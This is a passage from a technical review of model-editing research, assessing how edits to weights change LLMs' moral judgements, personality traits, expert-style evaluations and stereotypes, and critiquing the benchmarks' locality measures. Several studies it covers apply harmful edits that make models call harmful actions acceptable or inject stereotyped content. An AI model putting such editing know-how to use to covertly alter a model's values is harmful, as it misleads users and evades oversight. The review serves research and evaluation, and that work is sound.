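The differences between the theories suggest that $y$ is the old judgement. In a separate check on the unedited model, Ripa and Davies subtracted the probability of the new judgement from that of the old one. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care and virtue ethics. The neighbourhood scores follow the same order, with an average change after ROME edits of 0.0013 for utilitarianism, 0.0003 for deontology and 0.0000 for the other two. The measured change was therefore larger where the probability of the old judgement could fall further.

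That check also suggests that some of the edits may not have reversed a judgement. Ripa and Davies take it as a sign that the edits were valid, because none of the differences was significantly negative. But if GPT-2 XL was no more likely to call a list of special dates thoughtful than redundant, it had no clear judgement to reverse. The edit then gave the model a word for the action, which is easier than replacing an existing judgement.

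LoRA's score of 0.0009 is another reason to suspect that the measure is insensitive. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA to edit politicians' stances in Llama 3.1, the model lost almost all the stances it had attributed to other politicians on the same issue. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so LoRA could in principle disturb other moral judgements less, but this can't be established with a measure that barely changes for any method.

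The neighbours are also the kind ROME disturbs least. In factual tests on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and colleagues found that ROME raised the average probability of the edit's target from 0.3% to 1.0% on the same question about other subjects, but from 0.5% to 35% on other questions about the same subject. CounterMoral includes no other questions about the edited action, such as whether cheating on an exam harms classmates or how a school should respond.

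High scores on reworded verb phrases may even hide this kind of spillover. A model that has carried the edit over correctly will complete "cheating on an exam exemplifies" with "creativity", but so will a model that outputs "creativity" after any mention of exam cheating. Prompts such as "cheating on an exam is the opposite of" would distinguish the two.

Ripa and Davies call the neighbourhood scores promising at first glance, but they describe their evaluation method and prompts for locality as limited.

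### One edit and a thousand scenarios

Huang and colleagues assembled their benchmark, BehaviorBench, from existing collections of moral questions. Its 1,001 scenarios are divided into ten sets of about 100 and cover everyday social norms, actions in text-based games, short tests of particular moral theories, and dilemmas with two possible actions.

A behaviour edit has a scenario as its subject and an action as its target. For example, a model might say that, when discussing a group project, it gives teammates credit, and a harmful edit would make it exaggerate its own contribution. A judgement edit has an action as its subject and a moral verdict as its target. It changes how the model evaluates the action, not what the model says it would do. Huang and colleagues used the two sets of dilemmas for behaviour edits, because they offer a choice of actions, and the other eight sets for judgement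 edits. They edited towards both harmful and benevolent answers.

The main experiments compared ROME, the fine-tuning method FT-M and in-context editing, which puts the new behaviour or judgement in the prompt. MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, were about as effective in tests reported in an appendix. The charts of weight edits cover Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, all open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

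Huang and colleagues also tested 20 proprietary models, including Claude 3.7 and o3, but could only use in-context editing because they had no access to the weights. Benevolent edits worked much better than harmful ones on these models, and newer models generally resisted harmful edits more. These tests measure how a model responds to an instruction that is still in its context. If the instruction also affects the next scenario, that effect doesn't come from a change to the weights, so only the open models provide evidence about spillover from weight edits.

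On the open models, ROME and FT-M usually changed the answer to the edited scenario. Huang and colleagues then measured how a single edit affected what they call moral accuracy, the percentage of scenarios in a set for which the model gives the answer labelled morally correct. They report that moral accuracy shifted extensively, that ROME and FT-M shifted it more than in-context editing did, and that behaviour and judgement edits did not differ substantially.

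The extent of the shifts is hard to judge because Huang and colleagues show them as bars without printed values and give no figures in the text. In the version published in March 2026, the charts of the wider effect cover only harmful edits. The appendix to the longer version mentions five repetitions. These presumably used different edits, since the models always chose the most likely next word and repeating the same edit should have produced the same answers. Five edits would be a small sample for a claim about editing in general, given how unevenly edits spread.

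Moral accuracy is also a questionable measure for the hardest dilemmas. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the suffering of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The benchmark labels refusing as the good action and performing euthanasia as the bad one. Many people would disagree, so a fall in accuracy on this set shows that the model's answers have changed, but not that they have become less ethical.

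Huang and colleagues compared the moral theories separately for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, deontology was the most robust, and commonsense morality was in between. These results again come without figures or a statistical test. Each category has its own set of questions with its own wording, so the ranking could reflect how hard the questions are rather than differences between the moral theories. The comparison also seems to measure how well edits work within each category, which would not show whether an edit about justice changes answers about virtue.

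CounterMoral does not support the idea that deontology is especially robust. ROME's efficacy there was 1.0 for both deontology and virtue ethics, and edits under deontology held slightly more often when the action was reworded (0.30 against 0.28) and when the verb phrase was reworded (0.77 against 0.74). CounterMoral has no justice category, and its deontological edits are word associations about actions such as lying, so the two studies may be measuring different things under the same name.

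### Model, metric and neighbours

Model size cannot explain the disagreement between the studies. GPT-2 XL is much smaller than the models in BehaviorBench and has no training as a chatbot, so it may not have a consistent set of moral answers for an edit to disturb. But both studies also applied ROME to Llama 2 7B. Ripa and Davies measured an average change of 0.0014 on neighbouring actions in that model, which is higher than the 0.0003 in GPT-2 XL on the same edits but still tiny. Huang and colleagues report broad shifts in the chat version, so chat training might make some difference.

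The difference in metrics explains more of the disagreement between the two studies. Suppose that an unedited model gives "dishonesty" a probability of 0.05% after some action and "creativity" a probability of 0.02%, and that editing the model's judgement of a different action swaps the two probabilities. On CounterMoral's measure, the change is 0.0003, slightly less than ROME's average. On a test that asked the model to choose between the two words, the same change would count as a complete reversal. Both studies could therefore have observed similar effects, even though one reported almost perfect locality and the other a broad shift.

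The two studies differ more in their possible answers than in their choice of neighbours, since both mostly asked the same kind of question about other actions or scenarios. "Social rebellion" is an odd description of tax evasion, so a model is unlikely to extend it there. In BehaviorBench, a verdict such as "wrong" or "not wrong" suits almost any judgement question, much as "supports" and "opposes" suit any political issue. An edit that makes a model slightly more likely to give one of these answers could therefore affect hundreds of scenarios.

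The way an edit identifies its subject might also contribute. The subject of a BehaviorBench edit can be a whole scenario. If ROME takes its key from a final word or punctuation mark that many scenarios share, the keys for those scenarios could overlap more than the keys for short, distinctive phrases like "cheating on an exam". Neither study measured this overlap.

### A changed morality or a repeated answer

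If a model calls many harmful actions acceptable after one edit, its moral disposition may have changed, or it may only have become more likely to answer "not wrong" when asked for a verdict. The second change, answer bias, would still be a serious failure of locality, but it would be very different from the first because a model with only an answer bias might correctly explain why an action is harmful, or refuse to help with it.

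Answer bias can lower moral accuracy considerably, even when an edit has not affected how well the model tells right from wrong. For example, a model might judge 90% of wrong actions and 90% of acceptable actions correctly before an edit. If the edit makes it say "not wrong" in 60% of the cases where it would have said "wrong", whatever the action, its accuracy falls to 36% on wrong actions and rises to 96% on acceptable ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 66%.

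Huang and colleagues balanced the labels in their sets, so accuracy gives a partial check for answer bias. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on a balanced set, and this bias cannot push a model that started above 50% below that level. An accuracy well under 50% would therefore point to something else, such as a model that condemns good actions as well as approving bad ones. Separate scores for the actions labelled right and wrong would be more useful, but Huang and colleagues do not report them.

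Evidence from factual edits makes answer bias a likely explanation when the editing method is fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J raised the average probability of the edit's target from 0.3% to 56% on the same question about other subjects. Edits made with FT-M, a more restricted form of training, also spread badly when Cao and colleagues used it on politicians' stances. The case is weaker for ROME, which raised the average probability in Zhang and colleagues' test only to 2.5%. However, the targets in that test were mostly names that would rarely fit another subject, whereas a moral verdict fits nearly any subject.

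In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues saw no substantial difference in how far judgement edits and behaviour edits spread, which seems to count against answer bias. If the shift came from reusing a verdict, judgement edits should spread more, because the target of a behaviour edit can be a whole sentence, such as "I exaggerate my contributions", which is not a natural answer to other dilemmas. But the dilemmas also come in a version where the model answers A or B, and an edit could make one letter more likely. Open questions do not fully solve the problem. If the edited model repeated the sentence about contributions when asked what it would do about a shoplifter, it would fail to give the correct answer even though it had not adopted a new attitude to shoplifting.

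The only relevant control in either study is a set of general tests on Llama 3 8B. After harmful ROME edits, the model's score changed from 62.2% to 61.8% on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge and from 85.2% to 84.6% on whether one sentence follows from another. Both tests require the answer "True" or "False". Because the scores barely changed, general damage or a strong preference for either word is unlikely to have caused the moral shift. The results do not rule out a preference for "not wrong", because none of the general tests offers it as an answer.

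The arithmetic result in the same set of tests looks unreliable. Huang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B, before editing, solved 99.6% of school mathematics problems when told to reply with only a number. That score is hard to believe for a model of this size, especially since Cao and colleagues measured 84.0% for its successor on similar problems.

CounterMoral has no control for answer bias. Its neighbourhood score measures the probability of a judgement on other actions, so it could detect whether an edit had made the judgement word more likely across actions, but not whether the model's moral views had also changed.

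Asking each question in opposite forms is the most direct way to separate the two explanations. A model that has come to approve of lying should answer "no" when asked whether lying is wrong and "yes" when asked whether it is acceptable, whereas a model that merely favours "no" will answer "no" to both. Confusing the two is a practical concern, because Qin and colleagues found that factual edits often carry over to negated sentences.

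A second control would ask an edited model for the same verdict outside morality, such as whether a sum or a spelling is wrong. Researchers could also edit a fact or a spelling rule and then measure moral accuracy. Pope and colleagues found weak signs of ethical drift after factual edits, so some of the shift in BehaviorBench might come from the disturbance that any edit causes. None of these tests needs new methods, and the last would need only a few more runs of the existing benchmark.

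Benevolent edits could provide further evidence on whether editing changes a model's moral disposition or only biases its answers towards one verdict. A model that already judges both right and wrong actions well cannot improve much by repeating one verdict. If a single benevolent edit raised its accuracy on both, a change in moral disposition would therefore be a better explanation than answer bias.

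### How precise the edits are

Both papers credit editing with "surgical precision" and contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Huang and colleagues object that such training needs a lot of data and computation and can restrict a model too much in subtle situations. They also cite the steady scores on general knowledge and reasoning as evidence that behaviour edits have few side effects.

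These are good reasons to want a precise method, but most of the evidence concerns efficacy. ROME can make GPT-2 XL complete a sentence about exam cheating with "creativity" almost every time. That shows the edit is effective, but a precise edit must also leave everything else unchanged. General knowledge scores cannot show that an edit to a moral judgement is precise, for the same reason that they cannot show it for an edit to a political stance.

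Huang and colleagues say that editing can make both narrow adjustments and wider moral shifts. However, their definition of a successful edit requires the model's answers to stay the same on every input outside the edit, so a shift across hundreds of other scenarios counts as a failure. They also do not identify a setting that produces one effect without the other. An edit meant to change only a model's answer about group projects may therefore also change its answers about shoplifting.

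CounterMoral comes closer to testing precision. Its results for other actions are mildly encouraging, though its measure may barely detect change. The clearest limit it found for ROME is that edits don't carry over enough to other wordings. If someone edits the model's judgement of "stealing from a store", the old judgement will probably return most of the time when a user writes "shoplifting".

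## Editing the model's own views and personality

A question such as "What do you think of vaccines?" is about both vaccines and whoever answers it, so researchers can make either the topic or the speaker the subject of an edit. When the subject is the topic, the model's views on everything else should stay the same. An edit to the speaker should show in almost every conversation, so it needs a different definition of locality.

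### Sentiment towards one topic

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the narrower task of editing a model's sentiment towards a single topic. Their dataset, ConvSent, contains 15,989 topics, ranging from named entities to phrases such as "ghost hunting". Each edit makes the sentiment positive or negative, and its scope covers every way of asking what the model thinks of the topic.

Because an opinion has no single correct wording, the researchers had a larger chatbot write positive and negative replies about each topic in advance, and then measured how much probability the edited model gave to each kind. Their measure of efficacy, edit success, is

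$$\text{ES} = \sigma\left(\ell^+ - \ell^-\right)\cdot\min\left(1,\; e^{\,\ell^+ - \ell_0^+}\right).$$

Here $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log probabilities per token that the edited model assigns to replies with the right and the wrong sentiment, $\ell_0^+$ is the unedited model's average for replies with the right sentiment, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first factor approaches 1 as the edited model favours the right sentiment more strongly. The second falls below 1 if the edit has made sensible replies about the topic less likely.

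Drawdown measures how much an edit spills over onto other topics, so lower is better. It is the average difference between the model's next-word predictions on those topics before and after the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues later used the same formula for edits to facts.

An unedited model that favours neither sentiment scores 0.5. On a chatbot with 90 million weights, MEND scored 0.494, while SERAC, which stores edits outside the weights, scored 0.991 with no drawdown. SERAC did much worse in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), which used a larger model, the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Its edit success there was 62.75 out of 100, the highest of eight methods. ROME scored 45.79 and MEMIT 44.75, although about 97% to 99% of ROME's factual edits to the same model succeeded.

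Both ROME and MEMIT had a drawdown of 0.00, which could mean that the edits were perfectly local or that they did almost nothing. The edit success score does not show how much the edits did, because it barely responds to moderate changes. A model that favours the right sentiment by 0.2 nats per token scores only 0.55, even though a 40-token reply with the right sentiment is then about 3,000 times as likely as one with the wrong sentiment. The study gives no score for the unedited model, so 45.79 could be a small improvement or none at all.

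ROME's formula predicts little spillover between topics, since "bananas" and "vaccines" have different keys. An edit is more likely to damage answers to other questions about the same topic. After Mitchell and colleagues made their chatbot dislike bananas, it gave an allergy as the reason in one reply. An edit that makes a model speak well of vaccines might similarly change its answers about their side effects. ConvSent would not detect such a change, because all its locality questions concern other topics.

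### A personality trait for one topic

Mao and colleagues kept this narrow scope in their 2023 test set, PersonalityEdit, but replaced positive and negative sentiment with three personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits come from the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality. GPT-4 wrote opinions expressing each trait on 2,000 fairly popular topics, and the researchers filtered the opinions with a classifier and manual checks.

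Besides measuring edit success and drawdown, they had the edited models write replies and used the classifier to identify the trait in each one. The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Guessing at random among the three traits would give 33% in the last column.

| Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Replies with the target trait (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.8 |
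| SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | No fluent text |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.5 |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.0 |

MEND and SERAC barely changed the model's predictions on other topics, but neither edited its personality successfully. SERAC relies on a small added model, which had difficulty writing complete sentences. MEND also produced incoherent replies, and even after Mao and colleagues removed these, the rest expressed the target trait no more often than chance. With the two prompt-based methods, the model expressed the trait much more often, but its predictions on other topics also changed far more.

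Edit success ranks the methods in almost the opposite order from the written replies, and Mao and colleagues conclude that both edit success and drawdown may be unreliable for this task. One likely reason is the second factor in the formula. A prompted model may express neuroticism in its own words and so assign a lower probability to GPT-4's ready-made neurotic replies, which lowers the score.

Drawdown rises with any change in wording, so a drawdown of 23.83 does not show that a model told to be neurotic about one town became neurotic about the others. Running the trait classifier on replies about other topics would test this directly. Deleting the prompt also removes any spread it caused, whereas spillover from changed weights remains. Mao and colleagues cite ROME and MEMIT but did not test them, so PersonalityEdit does not show whether either method could give a model a trait on only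 one topic.

### Twelve edits to the word "I"

Hwang and colleagues tried to change a model's personality as a whole. Their method, PALETTE, makes twelve edits with r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME. Each edit changes one answer to a personality questionnaire based on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people by four pairs of opposite preferences. One pair is Thinking (deciding by logic) and Feeling (deciding by empathy and personal values). An edit towards Thinking might use a question about whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive, start the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by", and make "factual" the next word. The subject of the edit is usually "I" or "me".

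The researchers tested the edited models by having them reply to people describing emotional experiences. For each reply, GPT-4o divided 100% between the two preferences in a pair according to how strongly the reply expressed each one. The table gives the average share for the preference each set of edits was meant to strengthen.

| Target | Qwen2.5 1.5B: unedited | r-ROME | MEMIT | Mistral 7B: unedited | r-ROME | MEMIT |
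|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.475 |
| Introversion | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.530 |
| Intuition | 0.420 | 0.521 | 0.443 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.355 |
| Sensing | 0.580 | 0.685 | 0.521 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Feeling | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.627 |
| Thinking | 0.365 | 0.620 | 0.450 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.399 |
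| Perceiving | 0.492 | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.497 |
| Judging | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.545 | 0.512 |

Every set of r-ROME edits moved the model in the intended direction, by an average of 0.115 on Qwen and 0.054 on Mistral. The largest gain was for Thinking on Qwen, which rose from 0.365 to 0.620. On Mistral the same preference rose only from 0.381 to 0.444, so the model's replies still expressed Feeling more than Thinking. Telling Mistral which preference to show worked better than the edits for all eight targets. On Qwen the edits did better than the instruction for five of the eight, including Thinking, where the instruction lowered the score to 0.305.

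MEMIT's average gain was only about 0.02 on both models. Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT is good at making one fact hold consistently across contexts, and that this rigidity makes it poorly suited to editing personality, because people express a trait in many different ways. That is possible, but they did not test it, and a simpler explanation follows from MEMIT's formula.

MEMIT protects keys that are common in ordinary text, and "I" is a common word. For a single edit, the edited key $k_*$ receives a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change, where $s = k_*^TC_0^{-1}k_*$. If a share $f$ of ordinary keys equal $k_*$ and MEMIT gives ordinary keys a weight of $\lambda$, then $s$ is at most $1/(\lambda f)$. With the usual weight of 15,000 and one ordinary key in a thousand equal to $k_*$, $s$ is at most $1/15$, and the edited key receives at most about 6% of the change. If twelve edits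 were made together on exactly the same key, it would receive at most about 44% of their average intended change.

These are idealized limits for one layer, and the key at "I" varies with the preceding text. They still show why a method that works for footballers' names could be weak for a pronoun. ROME, by contrast, writes the full change however common the word is, because its constraint is exact.

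### What the edits to "I" leave alone

PALETTE is meant to change the model's personality across topics, so a change of tone in a conversation about television doesn't count as damage. An edit towards Thinking should still leave other traits, such as extraversion, unchanged. It should also preserve the model's factual knowledge, practical abilities and political stances, as well as the traits it attributes to other people.

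Hwang and colleagues checked the quality of the edited models' replies and their ability to write code. On Qwen, GPT-4o's ratings for naturalness and coherence stayed close to those of the unedited model for seven of the eight targets. Edits towards Perceiving, a preference for spontaneity over planning, lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5. The unedited model solved 14% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and the edited versions solved 10% to 14%. The coding results are weak evidence that the edits were harmless, because the unedited model already failed most of the problems and had little ability to lose.

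The published quality scores for Mistral and Qwen are identical in all 27 entries, including the programming scores. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same scores, so one set is probably a copying error. Hwang and colleagues use the Mistral scores to argue that the problem with Perceiving is common to different models, and that conclusion needs a corrected table to support it.

They did not measure untargeted traits, so their experiments don't show whether the model edited towards Thinking also became more introverted. When they edited Qwen towards introversion and Thinking together, the scores were 0.665 and 0.652, compared with 0.62 to 0.64 when they edited each trait alone. Extra edits towards introversion had not raised its score, which was 0.636 with twelve edits and 0.633 with sixteen, so the edits towards Thinking may also have made the model's replies more reserved.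 However, the differences are small, and a second run might not reproduce them.

The settings Hwang and colleagues used could also increase spillover. Their formula includes the protective matrix $C$, but their list of settings has it switched off. If they ran the edits that way, the change at any other key depended only on its unadjusted overlap with the key for "I". That could help a personality spread, but it would remove ROME's main protection for everything else.

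Hwang and colleagues' suggestion that the edits change the model's picture of itself is also doubtful, because the word "I" can refer to a user, a character in a story or someone quoted in the news. In their published example, a user writes about a good day at work and watching television. The unedited model responds with encouragement, while the model edited towards Thinking opens by calling the user's perspective interesting. The word "I" appears in the user's message but in neither reply, so the edit may have acted mostly while the model was reading about the user.

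To help separate these possibilities, researchers could ask an edited model to describe its own preferences, continue a first-person story and summarize a user's diary. If the edit also made the narrator or the user seem more logical, it would have changed the word "I" and not the model's own personality. To test untargeted traits and stances, researchers could use Persona, the collection of statements from Pope and colleagues' audit.

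### Where a model represents a trait

A personality edit can be local only if the model represents the trait separately enough from everything else. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, looked for the three PersonalityEdit traits inside 11 open models. They instructed each model to answer with a particular trait, recorded every layer's hidden state at the last token of the question, and trained a simple classifier to identify the trait from that hidden state.

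In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the information that the classifier could extract rose from an average of 0.42 in the first four layers to about 1.10 from layer 12 onward. Perfect identification of one of three equally likely traits corresponds to $\ln 3$, also about 1.10, so the middle and upper layers separated the traits almost completely. Because the prompt told the model which trait to show, the experiment locates the representation of a requested trait, which may not be where the model's usual personality is represented when no trait is requested.

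Ju and colleagues then used the classifiers for editing. For each new token, they shifted the hidden state at every layer just far enough for the classifier to assign it to a different trait. This left the weights unchanged but made replies take about three times as long. In one test, they prompted the model for one trait while editing toward another. With their method, 44.3% of replies from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed the trait they edited toward, compared with 32.7% with IKE and 30.3% with MEND.

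The averages hide large differences between pairs of traits. The edit turned agreeableness into neuroticism in 48.6% of cases but neuroticism into agreeableness in only 3.1%. Ju and colleagues point out that these two traits lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. That might explain why changes to extraversion are easier, but not why one direction works so much better than the other, since the distance between two traits is the same in both directions.

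The edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU, which served as a check for side effects. The trait classifier cannot show whether an edit also changed other traits, because it assigns each reply to exactly one of three. A person can be both extraverted and neurotic, so a fair test would score each trait separately.

Some evidence suggests that personality traits overlap inside models. In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The internal representations of openness and conscientiousness overlapped enough that the researchers developed an extra step to separate them. If a model represents two traits with similar directions, an edit aimed at one could easily shift the other.

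Traits may also share parts of the network with abilities unrelated to personality. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method, NPTI, which changes the activity of about 20,000 neurons (here, components of key vectors) per trait while Llama 3 8B is writing. The unedited model solved 75.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Strengthening a trait with NPTI lowered this by 16 percentage points on average, and weakening a trait lowered it by 41. Making the model less open to experience lowered it by 66 points, to below 10%.

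Zheng and colleagues conclude that many neurons serve both personality and general knowledge. The drop in mathematics performance is reasonable evidence that the neurons NPTI changes matter for other tasks. Their other argument is weaker. They plotted the model's internal activity for prompts describing a high or low level of a trait, and attributed the overlap between the two groups to neurons with several functions. But each point represents a whole prompt, so the overlap shows that some prompts produced similar activity without showing what any single neuron does.

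Their own method, DPN-LE, changes far fewer neurons. It compares each neuron's activity on 1,000 prompts that describe a high level of a trait with its activity on 1,000 that describe a low level. It keeps a neuron only if the difference in average activity between the two groups is more than 0.8 standard deviations and is also among the largest in absolute size. This leaves about 1,400 neurons per trait, or 0.5% of those in the layers it edits.

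The first condition alone would select many more neurons. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, 21% to 41% of neurons passed it, depending on the trait. Descriptions of a personality therefore affect much of the layer, and DPN-LE finds the neurons that respond most strongly rather than a separate group dedicated to personality.

Even so, changing fewer neurons did much less damage. A version of DPN-LE that gives more weight to the most distinctive neurons lowered the mathematics score by an average of 7 points when strengthening a trait and 6 when weakening one. But making the model less extraverted still lowered its score by 18 points, and making it more neurotic lowered it by 11.

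The comparison with NPTI somewhat favors DPN-LE, because Zheng and colleagues measured the losses at a moderate editing strength. At that strength, the weighted version of DPN-LE scored 7.84 out of 10 for expressing the target trait, compared with NPTI's 9.43, so part of its smaller loss may come from a weaker change in personality. DPN-LE scored about 9.1 in their main results, where they chose the best strength for each trait, usually a higher one. They also scored only the trait they were editing, so their results provide evidence about preserving mathematics and factual knowledge but not the rest of the personality.

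### Editing how a model evaluates

A person's views also show in how they evaluate other people's work. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to try to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce the judgement of nine individual experts. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave a new proposal exactly the same score as the expert had.

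Before editing, the model matched the experts' scores 16.1% of the time on average. One edit raised this to 21.7%, and the best result was 25.4% after six edits. Further edits brought no steady improvement. The average gain from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on the example. Fine-tuning did slightly worse than AlphaEdit for five of the nine experts but far better for some of the others. For one expert, it reached 45.9%, compared with 20.3% for AlphaEdit.

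The figures for individual experts come from edits based on the expert's professional background. When Lin and colleagues added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. They suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot easily put into words, and that criteria written down after the scoring may be rationalizations. The result also fits the difficulty of changing a politician's stance together with the reasons for it, although the longer text may simply have been harder for AlphaEdit to write into the weights.

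The gains varied with the quality being judged. At the best point in the series of edits, accuracy had risen from 18.2% to 44.5% on technical validity, but only from 1.2% to 6.6% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge technical validity largely from the proposal, whereas judging innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and values.

Answer bias could account for some of this. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the unedited model kept giving innovativeness scores that the experts rarely used. If an edit only changed which score the model gave most often, accuracy could rise even if the model was no better at identifying what the expert valued. Checking whether the edited model ranks proposals in the same order as the expert would show whether the edit changed the model's judgement or only shifted its scores.

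When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. All the published shares are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. If the 37.5% figure is roughly right, a model that matches an expert 35% of the time agrees with the expert almost as often as the expert agrees with their own earlier scores.

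Lin and colleagues chose AlphaEdit partly because its design limits side effects, but they did not measure locality. Their results therefore do not show whether an edit based on one expert's judgement of business proposals also changes how the model evaluates an essay or a job application.

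## Editing stereotypes and facts about social groups

An edit to one person's biography should leave other people's biographies unchanged, whatever their sex, race or nationality. If it does change them, the damage may be worse for some groups than for others, and a locality score that averages over everyone would hide the difference. An edit that targets a stereotype carries a more direct risk, because its subject is a whole group.

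### One person's biography and everyone else's

Halevy and colleagues built a test set, SEESAW-CF, to measure such effects. It contains 3,516 edits to a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. Of these edits, 2,108 come with questions about the same attribute in other people, and 2,266 come with questions about a different attribute of the edited person. These counts include 858 edits that have both kinds of question. Other prompts have the model write freely about the edited person.

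One edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test then covers people whose native language really is English, such as Barack Obama. If $o$ is the old answer, $o^*$ the new one, and $P$ and $P^*$ the predictions of the unedited and edited models about the other person, the change in confidence is

$$D = \left[P^*(o^*) - P^*(o)\right] - \left[P(o^*) - P(o)\right].$$

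Suppose the unedited model gives "English" a probability of 0.60 for Obama and "Dutch" a probability of 0.05, so the right answer leads by 0.55. If the edit changes these to 0.50 and 0.15, the lead shrinks to 0.35 and $D$ is −0.20. Halevy and colleagues averaged $D$ over test subjects of each race, gender and region of origin, and treated a negative average as damage.

This choice of test subjects hides the most obvious kind of spillover. In SEESAW-CF, unlike CounterFact, the new answer is correct for everyone tested, so an edit that makes the model more likely to answer "English" for other people raises $D$ and looks harmless. Something like this seems to have happened with gender. After MEND edits to GPT-J, the average $D$ for gender was between 0.89 and 0.98 in every racial group tested. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the model must have gone from being undecided or wrong to being nearly certain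 about people not mentioned in the edit. It would presumably assign the same gender to people who don't have it, but the test includes none of them.

MEMIT's formula also suggests that $D$ should usually rise, because the edit moves the value for a person whose key partly overlaps with the edited key toward the edit's target. For $D$ to fall, either the keys must overlap negatively, which reverses the sign of the change, or later layers must process the altered value badly. The table shows how often confidence fell after MEMIT edits. Each case combines one group with one attribute, such as Black people and citizenship.

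| Model | Race (of 30 cases) | Gender (of 8) | Region of origin (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 10 | 3 | 9 |

Mistral-instruct did worst, with lower confidence in 25.7% of cases by region of origin, 33% by race and 37.5% by gender. These results are less alarming than they sound, because the figure for gender is three cases out of eight, and nearly all of the model's significant falls in probability for racial groups were about 0.001 or less.

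Halevy and colleagues name Black, East Asian and Jewish people as the most affected racial groups, but their counts across the five models total 10 falls for Black subjects, 9 for white subjects, 7 for Jewish subjects and only 2 for East Asian subjects. The results from MEND are better evidence of unequal damage. When MEND edited someone's citizenship in GPT-J, average confidence about other people's citizenship fell by 0.22 for East Asian subjects, 0.10 for Black subjects and 0.03 for white subjects.

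The results on gender contradict each other and need correction before anyone relies on them. Halevy and colleagues conclude that gender edits reduce a model's confidence about the gender of Asian, Black and Middle Eastern people, among others. One of their tables shows that MEMIT raised GPT-J's confidence about gender in all five regions tested, but another gives the same numbers with minus signs.

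### The same person's other attributes

Edits damaged other facts about the edited person much more, as one would expect if those facts share a key. To test these facts, Halevy and colleagues ranked all the possible answers and checked whether the right one came first. The table shows how MEMIT edits to three attributes changed accuracy on the person's field of work, in percentage points.

| Edited attribute | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Llama 2 chat | Mistral | Mistral-instruct |
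|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | −10 | −38 | −2 | −29 | −29 |
| Gender | −17 | −32 | −6 | −31 | −33 |
| Citizenship | −5 | −31 | +4 | −34 | −22 |

The test has the model rank only fields of work, so the model cannot fail by repeating "female" or "China". The edit must have changed how the model ranks the fields.

Halevy and colleagues interpret this as strong gender and nationality bias. A model that stereotypes scientists as men might well move a physicist into the arts after an edit from male to female. But accuracy doesn't show which field the model chose instead. Changing a person's field of work, which has little connection to identity, also lowered accuracy on citizenship by 15 points in Llama 2 and 21 in Mistral-instruct. General damage to everything stored under the person's name could therefore explain much of the result. Counting how often an edited physicist moved into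 each field, separately for edits in each direction, would show how much stereotypes contribute.

The free text gives more direct evidence of stereotypes. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. Most gender edits changed male to female, and most citizenship edits changed a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one. The annotators scored each flaw, such as sexism or xenophobia, as 1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. After gender edits, the average for sexism was 0.51. After citizenship edits, the averages were 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism, all statistically significant. Edits to a person's field of work produced no significant increase in any flaw.

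The comparison partly guarantees this outcome. The annotators' definition of sexism includes tying women to certain professions and dwelling on their family lives, which a description of a man can hardly do. The annotators also knew what each edit had changed and which text came from the edited model. A fairer baseline would be the unedited model's descriptions of real women in the same professions. If those were equally sexist, the edit would have exposed stereotypes already in the model rather than created new ones. In either case, a transgender woman whose record someone corrected would be described in the same sexist terms.

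### One stereotyped sentence

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured how far a single stereotyped edit spreads. They made edits in five categories (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability) and, after each edit, scored the model on questions from all five.

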